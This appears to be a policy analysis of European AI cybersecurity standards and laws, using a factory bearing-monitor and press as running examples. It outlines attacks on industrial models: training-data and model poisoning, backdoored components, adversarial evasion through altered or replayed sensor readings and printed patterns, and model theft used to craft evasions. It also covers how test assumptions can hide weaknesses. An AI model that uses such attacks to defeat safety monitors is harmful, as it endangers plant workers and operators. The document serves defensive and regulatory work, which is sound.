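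Supporters sometimes overstate the protection the standard offers. In ETSI's announcement, Scott Cadzow, who chairs the responsible committee, said that the framework means organisations "can have full confidence" in AI systems that are resilient and secure by design. The standard's own warning about remaining risk is more accurate. If suppliers quote Cadzow's statement, buyers might stop asking about those risks.

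More specific documents could also build on the baseline. ETSI is preparing a report, TR 104 159, that applies the principles to generative AI and makes them more prescriptive where necessary. A similar document for industrial models could define the attacker, the sensors the attacker controls and the minimum detection rate.

### What a small manufacturer could ask for

Suppose a firm with 60 employees wants to buy a gateway with a finished bearing model inside. As an operator under EN 304 223, it shall carry out due diligence on the supplier and should make sure the supplier follows the standard. ETSI's guide suggests asking for evidence of compliance and, if there is none, reading the supplier's documentation and recording what it shows.

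The firm could put these requests to the supplier:

| Request | Status in EN 304 223 |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the model and every file that affects its output | Required for "model components" |
| A description of any threat the supplier found but couldn't resolve | Required |
| Security updates where possible, and a plan for when they aren't | Required |
| The sources of the training data | Recommended |
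| The findings of the supplier's security tests | Recommended |
| A new security test after each major update | Recommended |

The second request may be the most valuable, because the standard requires a supplier to disclose known threats that it has no fix for. But this duty covers only threats that somebody has identified, so a supplier that barely looks has little to disclose. The test findings would show how hard it looked. The firm should ask which attacks the testers tried, whether the testers knew about the defences, how far they could change the readings and how many failures the model still caught.

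The firm needs a contract to make the recommended items mandatory, changing "should" to "shall". The contract could also set a figure that neither standard supplies, such as the invented 85% detection rate for failing bearings under attack. ISO/IEC 27090 can help the firm choose which attacks to name in the contract.

The operator has duties of its own, and some are heavy for a firm of this size. It has to publish a policy on reporting vulnerabilities, maintain an incident plan and tell its mechanics before each model update. It also has to test the system, with the developer's support, before putting it into service. If the firm has records of only five bearing failures and the model detects all five, the firm can be 95% confident only that the true detection rate is above about 55%, even assuming no attacker. With so few records, it will have to rely largely on the supplier's tests.

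A supplier may not agree to any of this, because a customer buying one gateway has little bargaining power. A standard form would help, since the supplier could fill it in once for all its customers. For its separate code on software security, the UK government has produced a self-assessment form that suppliers can give to customers, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI and Cybersecurity Under the Spotlight*. A version for AI models could include the test results.

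## prEN 18282, the draft European standard for AI cybersecurity

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It doesn't specify how to achieve this or how much resistance is enough, so CEN/CENELEC wrote prEN 18282 to provide that detail. Unlike EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090, the finished standard could give companies that follow it a presumption of compliance with that part of the law, once the Official Journal cites it.

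Only part of the May 2026 draft is free to read. DIN, the German member of CEN/CENELEC, sells the full text from €149.80. The free sample contains the introduction, the scope, the full contents list and the definitions up to 3.2.35. For the requirements, in clauses 5 to 12, it gives only headings and page numbers, which show the subjects covered but not how strict the requirements are.

### From circumstances to documents

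The contents list gives the steps that a provider follows, in order. A provider is the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The right-hand column shows what each step could involve for the motor.

| Clause | Step | The motor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Determine the relevant circumstances | List the sensor, gateway, model file and training records, and who can reach them |
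| 7 | Identify vulnerabilities | The model depends on one vibration sensor and retrains every month |
| 8 | Identify threats | A contractor moves the sensor; someone deletes failure records |
| 9 | Determine the relevant risks | Estimate the harm from a hidden bearing failure and decide which risks to accept |
| 10 | Select and implement measures | Compare new training data with old data |
| 11 | Verify and test | Attack the model and count the failures it still detects |
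| 12 | Document | Record each step and write instructions for use |

CEN/CENELEC distinguish a system's environment (its long-term physical, digital and organisational setting) from its circumstances (short-term conditions that create or shape a risk). The gateway on the shop floor is part of the motor's environment, while a week-long maintenance shutdown that brings in 40 outside contractors is a circumstance. A supplier can describe the environment when it sells the product, but usually only the plant's operator knows about the shutdown.

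Annex D, which lists AI-specific assets, is normative, so it is part of the requirements. The annex with examples of threats, vulnerabilities and measures is informative, so a provider can ignore it and still comply.

The risk step gives the provider a lot of freedom. CEN/CENELEC define a cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of a loss and its probability, and a note to the definitions allows the probability to be subjective or expressed in general terms. Suppose an attack that hides a bearing failure would cost €50,000. A provider that expects one such attack per motor every 100 years calculates an average loss of €500 a year and might pay for a second sensor. A provider that expects one every 10,000 years calculates €5 and might do nothing. There are almost no public records of attacks on factory models, so an assessor would struggle to show that either estimate is wrong.

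### Five attack headings

Clause 10 groups its measures under five kinds of attack or weakness. The table paraphrases the definitions, which are in the free sample.

| Heading | What the definition covers | The motor |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating training data, or data that the system uses in operation | An intruder deletes past failures from the historian |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating a model's parameters, architecture, training process or pre-trained components | A downloaded component contains a backdoor |
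| Adversarial attacks or model evasion | Altering the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs | Small changes to the readings make a failing bearing look healthy |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting or inferring sensitive information about the training data, the parameters or the system's behaviour | A thief copies the model from a stolen gateway |
| Model flaws | Exploiting a weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation | The model treats missing readings as average ones, so jamming the radio makes any motor look normal |

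The last heading is the least familiar, and its definition is slightly inconsistent. It describes a flaw as a weakness "that is exploited", but a note adds that flaws exist independently of any attack. A supplier that relied on the quoted phrase could leave out a weakness that nobody has exploited yet. The note supports the more useful reading, which would require the supplier to look for such weaknesses.

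Under each heading, CEN/CENELEC sort the measures into five types. Against poisoning of the motor's training data, they might look like this:

- Prevent: restrict who can edit the historian.
- Detect: compare each new training set with earlier ones, so that missing failures stand out.
- Respond: stop the new model from reaching the gateway.
- Resolve: restore the deleted records and retrain.
- Control: run a fixed vibration limit beside the model, so that a corrupted model can't hide a failure alone.

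CEN/CENELEC use "control" for measures that limit or contain the consequences of an attack over time. This is narrower than in most security standards, where the word can refer to any safeguard. The five headings and five types combine to make 25 subclauses in about 11 pages, or less than half a page each. A final subclause covers generative AI, including large language models, and has little relevance to a bearing monitor.

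False sensor readings are hard to classify under this scheme. CEN/CENELEC's definition of an adversarial example requires a small change from a typical input, but readings replayed from last week are themselves typical. A model that classifies them as healthy is also behaving correctly, so the replay isn't clearly model evasion. It fits better under data poisoning, because that definition also covers data used in operation, and another note classes sensor data as operational data.

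A supplier could also argue that padding under a sensor is a physical security matter and so falls outside the draft. How the supplier classifies the attack matters because poisoning and evasion have separate measures and tests. If the supplier treats it as neither, it may never test how the model responds to a false but plausible reading.

### What the testing clauses cover

Clause 11 is roughly three pages long and has headings for poisoning resistance, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and "composite and red-team testing". The last could cover combined attacks. A tester might, for example, copy the motor's model from its outputs, use the copy to design false readings, and then feed those readings to the real gateway. Separate tests for theft and evasion could miss how much theft helps evasion.

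Subclause 11.2 covers "life cycle triggers", presumably the events after which a provider has to test again. If new training data is such an event, the supplier of a bearing model that retrains every month needs a test it can repeat 12 times a year, probably an automated one. Otherwise, the test results will soon be out of date.

Subclause 11.5.4 is headed "Attacker knowledge assumptions", a subject that EN 304 223 leaves open. These assumptions can decide the outcome of a test, as they did for the outlier detector that Arunkumar and colleagues tried on turbofan data. A supplier that assumed an ignorant attacker could truthfully report a perfect result, even if a thief could get the model file by stealing the gateway. The heading doesn't show whether a provider must assume a fully informed attacker or only state its assumptions.

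CEN/CENELEC probably leave providers to set and justify their own acceptance criteria, which subclause 11.9 covers. In the contents list, 11.7, 11.8, 11.9 and 12.1 all start on page 39, so the acceptance criteria take up only part of a page. That is enough space for a rule about how to set criteria, but not for a table of detection rates for different attacks, models and uses. A single number would fit, but it would make little sense to apply the same one to high-risk systems as different as machinery and recruitment software. The documentation clause is about as long as the whole testing clause, which also suggests that providers set and justify their own criteria.

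The draft also has no normative references, meaning outside documents that a user must apply to comply. A tester can use the formal methods in ISO/IEC 24029 but doesn't have to. The same would be true of the planned third part of that series, which covers statistical methods for assessing neural networks. That part was in its final ballot until April 2026, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

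### Objective criteria without guarantees

In the draft's scope, CEN/CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. Two of the four principles in the introduction seem to weaken that promise. Principle 3 lets a provider use alternative measures where specific techniques are "not reasonably attainable", if it can justify them in its technical documentation. Principle 4 states that the document "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks".

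There is a good case that this is honest risk management, because no test could support a guarantee against all attacks. The AI Act requires only that solutions be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. A monitor on a ventilation fan needn't meet the same standard as one on a pump that cools a chemical reactor.

The exception for unattainable techniques is also practical. A supplier whose gateway has too little computing power for randomized smoothing could compare the vibration reading with the motor's temperature and current instead. If the standard required one technique, some plants would have to stop using their models or ignore the standard, and the technique might be obsolete within two years.

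A signature check on model files has a clear pass or fail, so objective criteria don't have to be measures of robustness. Even for attacks on the model, an assessor could check objectively whether a provider met a target it had set beforehand.

The opposing case is that the provider decides nearly everything on which the result depends. Consider two invented suppliers of bearing monitors, each with a pass mark of 80%:

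| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | Only the model's answers | The model and its defences |
| Largest change to each reading | 1% | 10% |
| Failing bearings detected under attack | 92% | 74% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Supplier B may well have the better product, but it failed because it tested more honestly. To pass, it can improve the model, lower its pass mark or assume a weaker attacker, and the last two require no work on the model. If the standard accepts whatever the provider can justify, both suppliers could get the same presumption of compliance.

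The phrase "reasonably attainable" raises a similar difficulty. A firm with no specialists in adversarial attacks could sincerely conclude that adaptive testing is not reasonably attainable for it. It would record its justification in the technical documentation, which the AI Act requires mainly for regulators. The plant receives the instructions for use, and whether these must mention the missing test depends on subclause 12.7.

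The argument for honesty is convincing about guarantees, but it doesn't justify letting the provider choose both the attacker and the pass mark. Functional safety also starts from a risk assessment and accepts that some risk remains. Once engineers have chosen a safety level, however, IEC 61508 sets the maximum failure rate. CEN/CENELEC would need a similar rule linking each level of risk to a minimum attacker and a pass mark. Researchers can't yet supply well-founded numbers for the pass mark, but a committee could set a minimum attacker now, for example one who knows the defence and controls one sensor.

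According to the CEN/CENELEC project description that DIN published in November 2026, the standard should help organisations meet "applicable product regulatory requirements". The description doesn't contain the phrase "objective criteria", but it may just be a shorter summary, so this is weak evidence that the committee has changed its mind.

### What the draft leaves to other standards

According to the same description, the draft doesn't cover conventional cybersecurity and isn't specific to any sector. Its cross-sector scope follows a wider policy. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on assessing robustness under the AI Act, cites a report by the Commission's Joint Research Centre that favours a small number of requirements for all sectors, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary.

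A supplier of bearing monitors therefore has to combine several standards. prEN 18282 would cover the model, and others would have to cover the gateway's passwords, the plant's network and the security of its cloud accounts. Some of these are being developed. The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

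Dividing the work like this is sensible, because AI specialists have no reason to write new rules for passwords, but the parts depend on each other. Suppose the supplier tests its model only against input changes of up to 5%, because a secure gateway should reject anything larger. Another assessor then approves the gateway without knowing about that assumption. If an intruder later exploits a flaw in the gateway to send much larger changes, neither assessment covers the result. Because prEN 18282 has no normative references, it can't require compliance with a particular gateway standard.

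It is also unclear which standard covers ordinary faults. A sensor that slowly works loose can produce the same readings as one that an attacker has loosened, and the model should cope with both. In February 2026, ETUC described a related draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government information sheet on standards, gave that number to a draft on transparency and listed no draft on robustness. The sheet covers only major projects, so the robustness work may continue under another number. Until that draft appears, a supplier can't tell which faults prEN 18282 leaves to another standard.

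It is also unclear whether the standard would cover insiders. CEN/CENELEC define AI cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties", following the wording of the AI Act. A plant engineer who uses a valid historian account to delete failure records is malicious, but a supplier could dispute whether its customer's employee is a third party.

The draft is sector-neutral, so someone who knows the plant's process must also work out how to respond safely to an attack. A web service that detects evasion can block the suspicious user, but a plant that blocks its only vibration sensor can no longer monitor the motor. If the model can stop the motor, a false alarm could halt production. The draft's contents list has no heading for industrial control, real-time limits or equipment that stays in service for 20 years.

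CEN/CENELEC wrote the draft for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. It may not apply to the motor's monitor, because the monitor only helps to schedule maintenance. Principle 1 lets suppliers of other systems use the draft voluntarily, so a buyer could still ask for it in a contract.

### The enquiry and what can happen next

The draft entered public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the date in the catalogue. National standards bodies collected comments and prepared their votes. The Serbian entry for the CEN/CENELEC draft lists 6 July as the scheduled close, while comments stayed open until 14 July in Lithuania and 15 July in Germany.

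prEN 18282 is still a draft, and no result of the vote on it appears to have been made public by early December 2026. On 5 November, DIN's page for the CEN/CENELEC project still listed only the May draft. The catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, but it already gave that date in June, so the date doesn't indicate how the vote went.

If the vote was positive, publication could follow quickly. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the main AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a covered standard can skip its second vote after a positive enquiry, in which case comments from the enquiry are held for the next version. The first edition might therefore not address any requests for measurable acceptance criteria.

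CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes a similar route that will become normal for other European standards, with changes phased in from late 2026. Under that route, a second vote is still needed if the committee agrees to technical changes after the enquiry. Applying that rule to prEN 18282 would give a serious objection to subclause 11.9 a better chance, but would also cause further delay.

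prEN 18282 could still be published early in 2027 even if the enquiry vote is negative. The enquiry on prEN 18286, a related draft on quality management, closed at the end of January 2026. That draft fell short on both the number of countries in favour and their weighted population, and ETUC reported 1,288 comments. The committee planned a five-day meeting in March to discuss the disputed ones. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July, a little over five months after the enquiry closed. The same interval would take prEN 18282 to late December 2026.

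Public criticism of the draft's technical content is scarce, partly because the committee's working documents are confidential. Because of this confidentiality, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), writing before the enquiry, discussed only the draft's publicly known scope in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. Their main concern was AI agents, which carry out chains of actions using other software. They pointed out that recent surveys of attacks on agents had arrived too late for the drafting cycle, and that the January 2026 working documents didn't yet reflect them. The supplier of a non-agent system such as a bearing monitor faces the same problem whenever a new attack on sensor data appears after the committee has finished its text.

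On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness could let researchers who break defences check prEN 18282's testing clauses before suppliers begin to rely on them.

The European Commission promised to assess each draft it had requested before the draft went to public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The Commission's *General FAQ* describes a second review after publication, in which officials check whether a standard accurately reflects the law before they cite it in the Official Journal. They could refuse to cite prEN 18282 if they decided that its criteria were too loose to support Article 15(5). Suppliers have time to wait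 for that decision because the amended AI Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Meanwhile, CEN/CENELEC can still change prEN 18282 without notice, even if a supplier already advertises a monitor as compliant with it.

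## European law on AI in machinery and connected products

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them resilient and, "where appropriate", to address data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. But in July 2026, before anyone had to comply, the EU postponed these requirements and decided that they would no longer apply directly to machinery.

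The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it falls under either Article 6(1) or Article 6(2). Article 6(1) covers a system that is a safety component of a product regulated by EU safety law, or is itself such a product, if an outside body has to assess that product before sale. Article 6(2) covers a system used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or safety in the supply of water, gas or electricity. A model that only predicts when a bearing will wear out usually falls under neither.

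### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, in November 2025. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

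The Omnibus also moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product safety laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A laws, but hardly any of them apply to products covered by Section B laws, such as cars and aircraft. Article 15(5) will therefore not directly bind the maker of a factory press.

The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are binding rules that it adopts itself but that Parliament or the Council can block. The acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, and apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this period by two more. The Commission could therefore adopt the acts as late as the start of April 2028 and still meet the deadline,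 which would leave press makers four months to prepare.

The instruction to "reflect" Article 15 leaves the Commission some freedom. It could copy the list of attacks into the Machinery Regulation or replace it with a general sentence about manipulation. If the list were copied, a press manufacturer would have to address data poisoning by name, which it could overlook under the general sentence.

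Industry's main argument for delay was that the standards weren't ready. According to the law firm Cooley, companies and member states were seriously concerned about having to show compliance without them. A supplier would have had to decide for itself what "resilient" means, and a regulator might later have disagreed. Machine builders also objected to meeting two sets of requirements for the same component.

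Digital-rights groups opposed the Commission's wider digital package when it appeared because they saw it as a retreat from existing protections. The transfer of machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation. One objection is that the EU replaced an existing requirement with one the Commission has not yet written.

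The postponement is reasonable because no supplier could have passed a robustness test that nobody had agreed on. That reasoning doesn't support the transfer of machinery, because the transfer won't produce a standard any sooner. The transfer does spare press makers a second set of paperwork, and they can rely on the AI Act's standards until machinery has its own.

The transitional rule could make the delay much longer than it seems. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules start, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting those rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A supplier could sell one unit in July 2028 and identical ones for the next ten years. It's unclear whether retraining an AI model on new data would count as a significant change. If it does, the supplier has a reason not to retrain an ageing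 model. It's also unclear how far the exemption will help press makers, whose AI requirements will come from a different law.

### Protection against corruption

The Machinery Regulation's own rule on tampering, section 1.1.9 of Annex III, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers "corruption", meaning accidental or deliberate interference with a machine's hardware, software or data. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must protect safety-critical software and data, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, whether lawful or not.

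A press might use a camera and a model to stop when a hand comes too close. If an intruder replaces the model file, or the small file that rescales the images, section 1.1.9 clearly applies. It applies less clearly if someone sticks a pattern on a glove that makes the model miss the hand, because that person has connected nothing and changed no software.

Section 1.2.1 may cover the glove attack. It requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. Researchers have published attacks with printed patterns for years, so a press maker could hardly call one unforeseeable. But the Regulation does not specify how many patterns the model has to withstand, or how well.

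The same section requires a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Investigators could use the log to see when a press received a new model, but not whether someone had poisoned that model's training data.

CENELEC is writing a standard, EN 50742, for these rules. Work began in summer 2024, according to *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software to machine builders. By October 2026, national committees were voting on the final draft. The timing is tight because press makers need the standard in January 2027, and it gives a presumption of compliance only after the Official Journal cites it.

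The comment draft of CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025) gives manufacturers two ways to comply. Those that already use IEC 62443 can build on that series. Others can use a separate method that assigns each safety function a security level, from 0 for fully isolated networks to 3 for the most serious threats.

The draft treats risk differently from prEN 18282, which lets a provider estimate how likely an attack is. CENELEC's experts state that the probability of someone maliciously using a vulnerability "cannot be predicted" and that only its effect on safety can be assessed. A press maker therefore couldn't dismiss an attack on the grounds that it would happen only once in 10,000 years. The threat assessment still leaves room for judgement because, according to IBF Solutions, the maker rates how exposed the machine is, how capable an attacker might be and how much time the attacker would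 have.

The draft's contents list has headings for interfaces, cryptography, logging and software versions, but none for machine learning, training data or tests against adversarial examples. A model's parameters are data that can affect safety, so the general requirements should cover them once they are on the machine. CENELEC excludes external systems from the draft's scope, except for the machine's interfaces to them. So if the press downloads a new model from the maker's cloud, the standard would protect the download but not the data used to train the model.

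### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. That includes the motor's vibration sensor, its gateway and a forecasting program that runs on the gateway. It also includes a connected press, so the press maker must comply with both this law and the Machinery Regulation.

A manufacturer has to assess a product's security risks, design the product to address them and deliver it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The default settings must be secure, which should rule out a gateway that accepts a blank password. The manufacturer also has to list the product's software components and provide security updates for as long as people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years and longer for long-lived factory equipment.

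If the manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this reporting duty applies from 11 September 2026 and most others from 11 December 2027.

The duties could apply to the model itself. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A broad interpretation would include a model that misses failing bearings when someone slightly alters the sensor readings. The supplier would then have to correct the model, probably by retraining it, and send customers the new version. Under a narrower interpretation, the program is working as designed and the supplier has no such duty. Regulators could settle the question by publishing one example.

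The Act covers a manufacturer's remote data processing only if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A cloud service that calculates the motor's forecasts would qualify. One that retrains the model every month might not, because the gateway can keep making forecasts with the old model. The training data would then fall outside the Act, even though attackers poison models through that data. The text of the Act published by the Council of the EU calls for Commission guidance on remote data processing, especially for small firms.

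Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a product that the AI Act classes as high-risk counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's own requirements. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must still show that the product achieves the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so the manufacturer has to define that level.

The first standards for the Act, EN 40000-1-1 and EN 40000-1-2, came out on 18 November 2026. Part 1-1 defines terms, and part 1-2 sets out general principles for managing security from design to decommissioning. In its announcement, the European Commission gives examples such as smart door locks, routers, microcontrollers and password managers, but does not mention AI models or factory equipment.

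A supplier that applies the principles carefully could still list data poisoning among its product's risks. But general principles don't specify how a laboratory should attack a bearing model or what result it should accept. More than 30 forthcoming standards will set detailed requirements for particular types of product. Those for industrial components would be the natural place for a model test, though the two draft amendments to IEC 62443 that support the Act don't mention machine learning.

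### Three models and the laws that govern them

How much protection the law requires depends on what a model does and who supplies it. The table compares the press with two versions of the motor's bearing model.

| Model | Main EU law | What it requires against attacks on the model | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera model that stops a press | Machinery Regulation | Protection against corruption; AI requirements that the Commission has yet to write | 20 January 2027; 2 August 2028 |
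| Bearing predictor sold as software | Cyber Resilience Act | General product security | 11 December 2027 |
| Bearing model that a plant builds for itself | No product law | Nothing specific | – |

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French occupational-risk body, describes the Regulation as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The new AI requirements will apply only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends partly on whether an outside body has to assess the product. The Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment for machine-learning safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A maker of industrial presses could argue that a model it trains once and never updates doesn't evolve. If regulators agreed, that model might escape the AI requirements even though it performs the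 same safety function as one that keeps learning.

Liability may push press makers to do more than the text requires. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise them to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones exist, and to consider the state of science and technology. Research has now shown that many defences failed once an attacker knew how they worked. After an accident, a court might ask why the maker had tested only against attackers without that knowledge.

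The Omnibus made it less likely that the predictor sold as software is high-risk. According to the law's recitals, systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency have no safety function. Planning maintenance seems to fit that description.

But the new definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". If a monitoring program misses a faulty bearing, one plant may lose only a ventilation fan, but the same error in a reactor's cooling pump could kill people. The supplier may be selling the same program to both plants, and could try to avoid the high-risk rules by stating in the manual that nobody should rely on it for safety.

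The Machinery Regulation excludes most ordinary electric motors, because other EU laws cover them, but a motor and pump assembled for a particular job count as machinery. If the pump supplies drinking water and the predictor acts as a safety component of that supply, Annex III of the AI Act applies, and the Act's rules start on 2 December 2027. A predictor that customers use only through a website, with no product attached, may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

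The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that companies supply to others, so a plant that trains a bearing model for its own use has no duties under it. The AI Act covers systems that an organisation builds for itself, but its strict rules apply only to high-risk systems. General workplace-safety law still applies, and many manufacturers must also secure their networks under NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law. Either law might lead the plant to restrict access to its historian, but neither sets a test that the model must pass.

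A plant that builds the press's safety system itself is still subject to the machinery rules, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, counts anyone who makes a machine for their own use as its manufacturer. A plant that modifies a press it bought can also count as the manufacturer, if the change creates or increases a risk and calls for new protective measures.

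### How the AI standards are written

The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in 2023 and revised the request in 2025. The standards cover ten areas, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate areas. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the work. The Commission told the EU's ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that seven of its officials follow the committee's work and advise on the law but don't draft the standards.

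In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC have since prepared a technical report on how the standards relate to each other, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026).

The officials used a checklist and will use it again in the final review. It calls for reproducible tests and for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. If the officials applied it strictly, they would find it hard to approve a cybersecurity standard that lets each supplier choose which kind of attacker to test against and set its own pass mark. But they could also decide that a documented justification makes these choices less arbitrary.

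By October 2025 the work was so late that CEN-CENELEC adopted an exceptional procedure that lets drafts skip their second vote. It also lets a small group of experts already active in the committee finish the six most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for final comments. This saves time, but fewer people work on the text.

The procedure has produced at least one result with legal force. Digital Policy Alert records that the Official Journal cited EN 18286, a quality management standard, on 14 October 2026, three months after the standard was adopted. A provider that follows it is presumed to meet Article 17 of the AI Act, which concerns the provider's procedures, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. No cited standard yet gives the same benefit for Article 15(5), so a supplier can have an officially recognised quality system even if nobody has tested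 its bearing model by trying to attack it.

The Commission considered and rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for Article 17. Officials found that it defined risk differently from the AI Act, which is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights rather than risks to the organisation.

### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about the secrecy of this process. It argued that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so the public should be able to read the committee's minutes and find out whom its experts work for. It also claimed that a few large companies dominated the work.

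The European Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing working documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's members. The survey is limited evidence of influence, because one expert sent by a company can write most of a clause. The Commission admitted that it had no records of the experts' employers.

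In April 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission's president that important questions about transparency remained (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the standards' substance before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions, which the Commission doesn't have to follow. Until the rules change, a plant manager can't easily find out whether the experts who write the tests for AI models work for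 companies that sell those models.

The Commission could also write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications". In its reply to the inquiry, it said it had no plans to do so but promised to reconsider if the finished standards fail its review.
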